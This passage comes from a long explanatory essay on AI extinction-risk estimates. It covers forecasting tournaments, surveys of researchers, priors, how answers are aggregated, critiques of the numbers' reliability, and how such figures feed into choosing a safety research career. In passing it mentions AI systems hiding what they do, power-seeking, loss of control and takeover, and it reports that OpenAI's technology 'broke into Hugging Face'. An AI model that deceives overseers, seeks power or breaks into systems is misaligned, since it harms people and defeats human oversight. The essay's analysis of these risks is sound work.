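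The two groups agreed far more over longer periods. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant mental work. They disagreed about what would follow. The Institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, and the median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that people would still be needed for a long list of awkward tasks.

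When asked about the next thousand years, the concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to AI causing at least one of several very bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in people's well-being. Both the period and the outcome had changed from the earlier question, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each. A forecast for the year 3000 is also not worth much, as many participants said. Still, the sceptics took the risk seriously, and one wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

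### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, events had settled 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored them. Both groups had underestimated AI. Three of the questions asked how well language models would do on standard tests, and a fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. An AI reached that standard in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probability each group had assigned to what actually happened:

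| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four questions, and they gave the olympiad outcome nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the four results are far from independent, because all the questions were about the speed of AI progress and anyone who expected rapid progress would have done well on all of them.

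The experts' optimism about technology made their forecasts less accurate on other questions. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would be removing from the air, the experts by more. Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were much more accurate than members of the public, but individual forecasters were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that assumed trends would continue.

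The Institute found correlations close to zero between forecasters' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of the long-term risks, and none was statistically significant. So forecasters' accuracy so far gives no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates of extinction risk.

The AI results do give superforecasters a reason to expect advanced AI sooner, which should raise their estimates of extinction somewhat. But when asked after the tournament to assume that AGI arrives by 2070, they gave a median estimate of about 1%. Becoming certain of that arrival would therefore not bring them to the experts' 6% unless they also changed their minds about what AGI would do.

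More of the forecasts can be checked in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligence, will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

### Does knowing more make people more worried?

People who work on AI safety often suspect that sceptics don't know the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this on 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two-thirds of them academics. He asked how familiar they were with various ideas from AI safety and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI.

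Many respondents knew little about the safety literature. 21% said they were at least fairly familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad disputes, and 63% had at most heard of it. People who knew less were less concerned. For example, 41% of those less familiar with *scalable oversight* (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves) agreed that we can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 15% of those who knew the term.

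Field describes two views of AI, as a tool that people control and as an agent that they may not be able to control. He suggests that some scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

His data only weakly support that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated was about 0.23, so one accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in the other. Causation could easily run the other way, because people who are worried about AI read more about it than people who find the subject silly. Roughly ten respondents were safety researchers, who were much better informed and much more worried than the rest, and they alone may have produced a good part of the correlation.

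The sample is also small and partly self-selected. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% replied. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. Field also had most participants read a short warning about technology, while the others read a short, ordinary news article. The warnings had no clear effect on participants' opinions.

A longer event did seem to change minds. In March 2026 Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for about 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. They answered ESPAI's general question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies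 "proceed largely unimpeded". The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%.

These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, so we can't infer the public's opinions from theirs. One of the study's two authors also gave the talk. Some of the audience may have felt they ought to look persuaded. They answered straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted.

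Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates after the talk and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. People who knew a lot were about as worried as people who knew little before the talk, and less worried after it. The similarity beforehand counts against Field's explanation, at least for this audience.

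An hour with a persuasive speaker can evidently shift the views of someone who has never considered the matter, perhaps because they have learned something important or because they haven't yet heard the best replies. Neither reason explains why sceptics in the 2023 project hardly changed their views after spending 80 hours on the arguments. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) also observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted largely by language models under human direction.

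### Different starting points

Two people can agree about all the evidence and still disagree about the conclusion if they started with different credences, or *priors*. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from evidence, is easiest to apply to odds:

$$\frac{P(D \mid E)}{P(\text{not } D \mid E)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(E \mid D)}{P(E \mid \text{not } D)}.$$

Suppose a concerned person puts the probability of catastrophe at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 0.12%. Both then learn something that is ten times as likely if the world is heading for catastrophe as if it isn't. The concerned person's estimate rises to 71% and the sceptic's to 1.2%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet they are now 70 percentage points apart instead of 20. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times as likely if the world is heading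 for catastrophe.

In the 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute found that sceptics and concerned participants started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which would make sudden extinction unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happens when a more intelligent species arrives, such as the extinction of many large mammals after humans reached new continents. Both views have some merit. Most predictions of upheaval fail, and forecasting no change did well in the tournament. But assuming no change is of little use for judging an unprecedented event, and the superforecasters underestimated the pace of AI progress in particular.

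Different priors explain why people can talk for weeks without converging, even if nobody is biased. But they don't fully explain what happened, because the two groups also interpreted the same evidence differently. The concerned participants gave weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments improve forecasts. Someone who distrusts this kind of argument will hardly change their mind when given another one, however good it is.

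### Whether anyone will step in

A forecast of extinction depends partly on how the forecaster expects society to respond to the dangers of AI. The Institute lists this response among the main things the two groups disagreed about, along with how soon AI will far surpass us, how often it will develop dangerous goals, and how hard it will be to kill everyone. In the tournament, some teams expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the risk would be obvious, while others expected people to hand those systems over because doing so would be much more efficient.

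This is the only one of these disagreements where real events demonstrably changed some estimates. The three concerned participants who were encouraged by the public reaction to GPT-4 had learned nothing reassuring about AI itself. It is hard to say how much of the whole gap comes from this disagreement, but the Harvard question suggests a way to find out. If sceptics and concerned people both estimated the risk on the assumption that nobody would restrain the companies, any remaining gap would have to come from something else.

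### The company people keep

About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of its superforecasters. The concerned participants in 2023 also came largely through the effective altruism community. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group too, and they have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with each other. Since both the high and the low estimates come from people who know each other, agreement within either group is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of strangers.

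Temperament may also explain some of the disagreement. The sceptics in 2023 were more likely to meet deadlines and spent longer on each question. Some early readers of the report guessed that the concerned group would score higher on openness to experience, but nobody had tested the participants' personalities.

There is better evidence that people follow their peers. For both groups in the 2023 project, one of the most informative cruxes was whether their peers would change their minds about AI risk. The Institute thinks this is mostly sensible. If people whose judgement you trust have changed their minds by 2030, they have probably learned something. But they may be watching you for the same reason, and if everyone waits for the others to change their minds first, the group can keep a mistaken estimate for a long time.

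## How far can these estimates be trusted?

Months of debate changed few minds in the forecasting projects, perhaps because the participants had so little evidence to debate. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should disregard the numbers. They don't object in principle to putting a probability on a one-off event, but they think that nobody has a good enough method for this one, and that a government should give people a better reason than a forecaster's hunch for restricting what they may do.

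Most of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still applies to choosing a career, because an unreliable number can mislead a private person as easily as a government. But a career choice, unlike a government policy, restricts nobody else, and they accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

### What could back up a number

Most risk estimates are based on past cases. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of similar drivers, called the *reference class*. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that the insurer's choice of which drivers count as similar might change the estimate by only 20% or so. For extinction from AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. None of these cases shows whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one. In effect, the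 sceptical participants of 2023 had picked slow social change as their reference class, while the concerned participants had picked the arrival of a cleverer species, and they had only their own judgement for deciding which fitted better.

A good theory can make up for missing cases. Nobody has watched an asteroid end a civilisation, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use them to estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison relies on shaky assumptions and doesn't address loss of control. Carlsmith's six premises have the form of a theory, but he chose every probability by judgement.

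Forecasters must therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%, and three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. The superforecasters' record is a reason to trust them more, but they earned it mainly on geopolitical questions that were settled fairly soon, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that one can't tell from such a record whether someone exaggerates very small risks.

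Suppose two forecasters, F and G, both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it. G does too, but never goes below 1%, even for one-in-a-million events. F is the better forecaster, but if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, F needs on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of outscoring G under the logarithmic rule, which scores a forecaster by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, F needs about a trillion.

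These figures are so large partly because F and G forecast different events, so luck affects their scores far more than the tiny difference in skill does. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic rule, or about a thousand if every question also concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. People who exaggerate more are easier to detect. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 300 events whose real chance is one in a million will expect three to happen, and almost certainly none will. Researchers could therefore test people's skill at judging rare events in general. But because superintelligence has no reference class, they would still have to assume that someone who is good at judging dam failures and stock market crashes is also good at judging superintelligence.

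Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high. People often go into AI research because they believe AI will change the world, and people with a high p(doom) may be more drawn to forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a high p(doom) has become a way for AI safety researchers to show commitment. They deliberately leave out reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk, because they think the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict AI. That may be a fair rule for making laws, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know how likely extinction is. At least one known error was in the opposite direction, since both groups in the tournament underestimated how fast AI would improve.

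### Could anything prove an estimate wrong?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that people can't test these claims. Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* reports that she told CNN scientific claims have to be falsifiable, or they turn into something like religious arguments. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called the percentages "absolutely unscientific" in the AFP report that Prothom Alo carried, although he too wants governments to regulate AI.

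A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 is almost impossible to falsify. Nobody would be left to check it after an extinction, and survival would be consistent with it, because a 90% chance of survival is part of the same forecast. Astral Codex Ten asks who will have been right if humanity reaches 2100, the people who put the risk of extinction by then at 3% or those who put it at 0.4%. If you trust both estimates equally today, 74 years of survival should raise your confidence in the lower one only from 50% to 50.7%, because survival is 97% likely under the first estimate and 99.6% likely under the second.

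Low estimates are no easier to test than high ones, so the difficulty of testing is a reason to distrust both. The most extreme position may be the most testable. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods. That claim would be false if someone built it that way and people were still alive decades later.

Khlaaf's demand is easier to meet for the individual steps of the argument. Researchers can test whether models hide what they are doing, whether an AI can run a biology laboratory by itself, and whether robots can build more robots. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project has written two scenarios, "AI 2027" and "AI 2040", whose details readers can compare with events. His broader claims are harder to test. When CNN asked whether he had any doubt that the present path leads to superintelligence, he said it would happen unless people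 deliberately stopped it. That claim would be very hard to refute without a date.

### Acting on a number you don't trust

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments adopt policies that suit a range of estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. They reject restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably *increase* existential risk. A reader replied under the essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is tiny, but not if it is large.

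Some estimate gets into almost any decision about AI, as it did into Huang's argument with Hinton. A precautionary rule that tells governments to avoid possible catastrophes doesn't remove the problem, because somebody still has to decide which catastrophes are plausible enough to count. (Narayanan and Kapoor point out themselves that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion.)

Stating a probability at least lets other people argue with it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, defends probabilities because they let people track who forecasts AI progress well and can be used alongside scenarios and other tools. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that both groups in his tournament might be wrong, but that their numbers give other people a starting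 point for explaining why they are more or less worried.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers help people communicate. Their example is Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who counted herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor would reserve that label for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, without giving a number, nobody would have noticed how differently she was using the word.

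People can also make decisions without settling on one number. In his newsletter, Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, quotes a risk researcher who suggests first working out at what probability you would choose differently, then asking which probabilities are plausible. If you would do the same thing anywhere between 10% and 90%, you can stop estimating. The tournament's two groups could have stopped early, since both gave AI the largest share of new researchers despite their very different estimates.

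An *imprecise credence* formalizes this idea by replacing a single probability with a set of them, usually a range. Suppose a town council thinks the chance of a flood next year is between 1% and 10% and can't narrow it down. A flood would do $200 million of damage, and a barrier would prevent all of it. By expected value, the barrier is worth buying if it costs less than $200 million times the probability of a flood.

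| Price of the barrier | Worth buying above | Decision with a credence of 1–10% |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.5% | Buy |
| $10 million | 5% | Undecided |
| $40 million | 20% | Don't buy |

Decision theorists disagree about the middle row. Some would let the council either buy or not buy. Others would have it plan for the worst probability in the range, which means buying, since a 10% chance of losing $200 million is an expected loss of $20 million. But that amounts to treating 10% as the true probability. People who couldn't justify a single number can't show that the range should stop at 10% either.

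Learning more doesn't always narrow a range, either. The alarming evidence in the earlier example of Bayes' theorem would widen a range of credences from 0.12–20% to 1.2–71%.

Another of the essay's readers pointed out that even a precise and accurate p(doom) wouldn't show how much any further effort would help, and giving a range doesn't solve this. If an asteroid were on course for Earth, people could compare the likely results of doing nothing and of trying to deflect it. It is hard to say what doing nothing would mean for AI, because companies make their systems more controllable anyway in order to sell them, and a p(doom) already includes a guess about all that work. People can still try to estimate the effect of a particular project separately, so the reader went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

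### How the question changes the answer

The Forecasting Research Institute found that a question's format can greatly change people's estimates. It asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample first saw ten examples of known odds, such as a 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. For extinction from any cause, the median fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million.

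Neither answer looks like a settled belief. People who answer in percentages may think of whole numbers between 1 and 99, where 2% already seems very small. Odds bring lotteries to mind, and the examples may have pulled the answers down further. One example was the 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn becomes US president, and the median respondent rated extinction from AI a third as likely. The Institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A survey could test this by asking for odds after giving only common examples, such as the roll of a die, or by asking for percentages after giving rare ones.

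The format of the question probably sways experts and superforecasters less than the public, because they are more used to small probabilities and many already had a view. Grace and colleagues say that a similar effect might still influence the AI researchers in ESPAI, but note that respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers. The Institute did not try the odds format on the tournament's participants. Even an effect thousands of times weaker than the public's would matter. If a change of format lowered the researchers' answers by a factor of 100, the 2023 median of 5% would become 1 in 2,000.

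ESPAI's questions about dates show that wording affects researchers' answers. In 2024, they gave a date of 2042 for automating every *task* and 2098 for every *occupation*, and a similar gap has appeared in every wave. Grace and colleagues offer several possible reasons. Only the task question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The occupation question comes after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and thinking through real jobs may make automation seem further off. Some people may also think only of physical work when they read "occupation", or answer when companies *will* replace workers instead of when they could.

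The way a question was asked had another large effect in the 2023 wave, and this one is harder to explain away. Half of the respondents named the year by which they saw a 50% chance of machines doing every task, which gave a forecast of 17 years. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within certain numbers of years, and their answers implied 34 years. Any estimate of extinction within a decade that relies on these dates also depends on how the question was asked.

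### Five answers and three averages

A survey also needs a way to turn many answers into one. Say five people put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The median is 5% and the mean is 13.2%. A third summary, the *geometric mean of odds*, converts each probability $p_i$ to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the $n$th root and converts the result back:

$$\bar{o} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}.$$

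For these five people it gives about 3.5%. The three summaries react very differently when one person changes their mind:

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10%, 50% | 5% | 13.2% | 3.5% |
| The 50% becomes 99% | 5% | 23.0% | 8.2% |
| The 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 5% | 13.2% | 0.9% |

The median best describes a typical respondent, and careless or joking answers at the extremes hardly affect it. But it also doesn't reflect how high the more worried respondents' estimates are.

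The mean makes sense if you think one of the five answers is right but have no idea which. Each then has a one-in-five chance of being right, so your own probability should be the mean of the five, 13.2%.

The geometric mean of odds suits a case where all five people are making noisy guesses at the same thing and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low. It also gives the same result whether the group combines its answers before or after updating on new evidence. If the group learns something ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, the geometric mean gives 26% either way, while the arithmetic mean gives 60% if the group combines first and 38% if it updates first. However, if one person answers 0%, the geometric mean is also 0%, whatever the others answer.

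Some superforecasters in the tournament answered zero. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* compares the usual ways of combining the tournament's forecasts and finds that the highest result was between 12 and 179 times the lowest, depending on the category of risk. Individual forecasts differed far more, with the 95th percentile at least 66,000 times the 5th even without the zeros. The estimate therefore depends much more on whose forecast you trust than on how you average them.

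The same choice arises within one person's estimate. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry for an essay contest on AI forecasting, argues that "means are misleading" when a person's uncertainty about the steps spans several orders of magnitude. Bates's best estimate of the risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI is about 1.6%, and he thinks the risk is more likely than not below 3%. In a comment on the forum version, *Dissolving AI Risk*, he says there are fairly sound reasons to use the geometric mean of odds by default, but also a reasonable argument for simple means.

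The argument for simple means is stronger for someone weighing up expected values. Suppose you think the real risk is equally likely to be 0.01%, 0.1% or 10%. You can truthfully say that it is probably no more than 0.1%, but the probability you should act on is the mean, about 3.4%, nearly all of which comes from the one-in-three chance that the risk is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor note that under scoring rules forecasters score best by reporting this mean, although the median may be closer to what people ordinarily call a belief. A reader who takes "3%" to mean that the risk is probably around 3% will therefore misunderstand some forecasters who have correctly reported a mean.

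### Asking the machines

In November 2026, Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers ESPAI's general question, five times at each reasoning setting. Their risk estimates clustered closely around 10%, and the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of their answers.

So many matching answers could look like strong confirmation, but averaging only helps if the errors are at least partly independent. If any two of $n$ respondents have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as accurate as that of

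$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent respondents. With a correlation of 0.5, the 241 models are worth about two. The real correlation may well be higher, because developers train their models on much the same text, including surveys and articles about p(doom).

Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, but it is less clear which estimates they are repeating. Their 10% matches neither the median (5%) nor the mean (16.2%) of the researchers who answered the same question in 2023. AI Impacts published its 2024 median of 10% only in September 2026, too late for most of these models to have learned it. Ord's one in ten, the many headline figures from 10% to 20%, and the habit of choosing round numbers are more likely explanations.

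Some of the results don't look like simple copying of published estimates. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Longer reasoning hardly changed the models' best guess but raised the top of their range. Kauk considers whether models might be starting to draw on knowledge of their own abilities, and says his data fit this but do not show it. More expensive models could also just be better at remembering what people have written. One way to check would be to train a model without the published estimates and see whether it still answers 10%.

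Human forecasters share sources too. Narayanan and Kapoor make this point about surveys, where averaging can't remove a bias that most respondents share. By the same formula, the 1,321 researchers who answered ESPAI's general question in 2023 would be about as informative as ten independent ones if their errors had a correlation of 0.1. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about future tournaments that reward people for predicting one another's forecasts. Participants will know the 2022 medians and may find it safest to stay close to them, so a later tournament could show more agreement even if nobody had learned more about AI. Chatbots that answer "about 10%" to anyone who asks could have the same effect on the public.

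### Who gains from alarm?

Sceptics also distrust the numbers because of who gives them. Anthropic and OpenAI will probably sell shares to the public soon, and AFP reports that some sceptics think scary warnings make AI look powerful and worth investing in. In the Los Angeles Times' *How AI could put humanity at risk* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, dismisses the extinction arguments as science fiction. He says they appeal to the leading companies because they help recruit certain kinds of people.

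A motive for making a claim doesn't make the claim false, but it does make it weaker evidence. If a company would warn of extinction whether or not it saw any danger, its warning is not evidence of danger.

However, a commercial motive can't explain where these estimates came from, although it might help explain why companies repeat them. Researchers' median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was already 5% in 2016, years before either company had a chatbot to sell, and Ord published his estimate of one in ten in 2020. The ESPAI respondents come from across the field, and most have no product that a frightening answer would help advertise.

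Some people have also acted against their commercial interest. Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", which is unlikely to have been an attempt to promote either company. In July more than 1,000 tech employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, asked the US government to support a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI, and in August OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks. These last two actions are weaker evidence, because a coordinated slowdown would also hold back competitors, which could suit a company that is already ahead, and OpenAI's pause was short and came after its technology had broken into Hugging Face.

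The publicity has not obviously been good for business, either. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), Coxon's resignation left lawmakers, investors and millions of other people asking why anyone is racing to build something its own makers think could destroy us. Money could also bias people towards calm as well as alarm. Huang, who put the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero, sells chips and would probably sell fewer if AI development slowed.

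Guerrero-Saade's point about recruiting is harder to answer, because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. A company that talks about extinction will attract people who already worry about it, and once they arrive they will mostly hear from colleagues who worry too. Success might also mislead sincere people. Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford, told CNN that getting a machine to do something nobody has done before is a profound experience that can lead people to expect progress without limit. Estimates from inside the companies may therefore be honest and still come from an unusually worried group. It would help anyone thinking of joining because of these estimates to also ask people who know the technology as well but chose to work elsewhere.

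## How does a probability of extinction become a reason to choose a research career?

Matthew Khoriaty turned down a software engineering job at Amazon that paid nearly $200,000 a year and took a fellowship with the AI safety nonprofit Pivotal for a third of the money. He said that "the world is at risk" and that he wanted to help reduce the risk, according to Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026).

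Someone could agree with him about the risk and still have no reason to take the fellowship. The full argument for a career like his needs at least five premises:

1. There is a substantial chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe.
2. Research can reduce that chance.
3. Few people are doing the research.
4. One more person would make a difference.
5. That difference is worth more than anything else the person could do with their career.

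ESPAI's median of 5% to 10% is evidence for the first premise and none of the others. If geologists gave a volcano a 10% chance of destroying civilisation next week, that would be alarming, but it wouldn't be a reason to enrol in a geology course, which would take too long to help. Most ESPAI respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, but that preference doesn't show how much the research would achieve.

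The argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* is even shorter. It starts from a chance of at least 1% that superintelligence arrives within five years, adds that we can't be confident humanity would long survive it, and concludes that the world should be careful and do research. The world could do both without any particular reader changing jobs.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

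People in the effective altruism movement usually compare problems by three factors. *Importance*, also called scale, is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. *Tractability*, or solvability, is how much of the problem extra work would solve, and *neglectedness* is how little work people already do on it. With suitable units, the three multiply to give the good that one more person does:

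$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{extra person}} = \frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share of problem solved}} \times \frac{\text{share of problem solved}}{\text{doubling of the field}} \times \frac{\text{doublings of the field}}{\text{extra person}}.$$

Neglectedness matters because people tend to do the most promising work first. The tenth researcher in a field can pick up an obvious project that nobody has had time for, while the ten-thousandth may have to look hard for one. But a problem may be neglected because others tried it and made no progress, and a very small field may not have enough experienced people to train newcomers.

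The careers organisation 80,000 Hours uses this sort of reasoning to rank AI above climate change. In *How to use your career to reduce risks from AI*, it guesses that the chance of temperatures rising enough to cause human extinction is below one in a million, and notes that the world already spends hundreds of billions of dollars a year on climate change. It says it has helped more than 1,000 people move into work on AI risk.

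In 2022 the 80,000 Hours profile of the problem, written mainly by Benjamin Hilton, put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI at around 10% over the next 100 years. Hilton based this on other people's estimates, and noted that some experts gave 0.5% and others much more than 50%. He estimated that around 300 people were working directly on the problem, with a 90% interval from about 100 to 1,500, and that the world had spent around $50 million on it in 2020. *Summary of 80k's AI problem profile*, which covers the older profile, gives about 400 researchers and says that research to make AI more capable received roughly 1,000 times as much money as safety. Hilton called the problem "moderately tractable" but said he was highly uncertain about that.

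80,000 Hours' current profile is *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, which Cody Fenwick and Zershaaneh Qureshi wrote in 2025. Qureshi says the older profile made a mostly theoretical case, while the new one draws on recent experiments. The new profile no longer gives an overall probability. It reports the range from Carlsmith's reviewers, ESPAI's 5%, and the persuasion tournament's 3% and 0.38%, then says that even "a 1% chance" of something as bad as extinction is worth taking very seriously.

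Replacing 10% with a threshold of 1% makes the argument harder to refute, because it still holds if the risk is only 3%. But a threshold can't rank problems, because several might pass it. 80,000 Hours still calls AI one of the most pressing problems, partly because it has consistently found an existential catastrophe from AI more likely than one from any other cause. That comparison again requires the uncertain estimates.

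80,000 Hours also compares the risk to a plane with a one-in-a-hundred chance of crashing. You would want people working to make that plane safer, but whether you should become an aircraft engineer also depends on how many engineers are already at work, whether they can fix the fault, and how good you would be at the job.

### Nanda's one per cent

Neel Nanda made a similar argument in a 2022 blog post, soon after joining Anthropic. In *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* ("EA" is effective altruism and "x-risk" is existential risk), he claimed that if AI has at least a 1% chance of causing human extinction within your lifetime, that is enough to justify working to reduce that risk. His threshold for engineered pandemics and similar biological risks was 0.1%.

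Nanda wanted to remove moral philosophy from the argument. People who made the case for this work often started with the enormous number of people who might live in the future. He thought this put newcomers off needlessly, because something that might well kill everyone alive matters on almost any reasonable moral view. He doesn't think of himself as a longtermist (someone who holds that effects on the far future are a key moral priority today), and he gives people alive now more weight than distant generations. He said his disagreements with other effective altruists on these points made almost no difference to what he did.

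His case for the 1% starts with the human brain. Evolution produced it by a very inefficient search, and it had to fit through the birth canal, so he thinks it quite plausible that engineers will eventually do better. Gorillas are less intelligent than humans and survive mostly because we want them to, and we might end up in their position. He then summarizes Carlsmith's argument that capable systems might seek power. Nanda thought this argument was plausible enough to justify 1%, though not obviously right. His own estimate was 10–20%. In September 2026 he said the chance of extinction was at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Standard's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risks*.

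A low threshold lets people agree on what to do while disagreeing about the risk. The median AI expert's estimate in the tournament was above the threshold, although the median superforecaster's was not. According to 80,000 Hours, even Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have argued that AI is easy to control, put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover at roughly 1%.

Nanda concedes in his caveats that it is reasonable to disagree with spending so much effort on a disaster that might not have happened anyway, though he notes that we expect bridges and planes to fail far less often than one time in a thousand. He also thinks someone could accept his argument and still justifiably consider climate change, global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. Such a person would accept the first premise of the career argument and reject the fifth.

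A reader commented on *Simplify EA Pitches to “Holy Shit, X-Risk”* that calling the risks really important leaves out much of why they are the best thing to work on. The reader is right that the 1% isn't enough by itself. Nanda says he considers the risks tractable, but he doesn't argue for it, and his threshold would be the same if a million people were already working on AI safety or if their work couldn't help.

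### What one more person adds

Simple arithmetic can show how much the missing premises matter. Say that $N$ people work on reducing the risk, and that doubling their number would lower the probability of an existential catastrophe by $d$. Suppose also that returns are logarithmic, so that every doubling achieves the same reduction. Going from 1,000 people to 2,000 then does as much good as going from 2,000 to 4,000. The total reduction from a field of $N$ people is

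$$R(N) = d \log_2 N = \frac{d \ln N}{\ln 2},$$

and one more person adds approximately

$$R'(N) = \frac{d}{N \ln 2}.$$

With $d$ at one percentage point and $N$ at 1,000, this comes to about 0.0000144, or 14 *microdooms*, where one microdoom is a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. Multiplying this reduction by the 8.3 billion people alive gives about 120,000 expected lives saved, more than almost anyone could hope to save in an ordinary job.

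Nobody has measured $d$, so both inputs are only illustrations. Other choices give very different results:

| People in the field ($N$) | Reduction from doubling it ($d$) | Microdooms averted by one more person | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 percentage point | 14 | 120,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 points | 0.14 | 1,200 |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 1.4 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 points | 0.014 | 120 |
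| 1,000 | −1 point | −14 | −120,000 |

In the last row the field does more harm than good, so each new person makes a catastrophe more likely.

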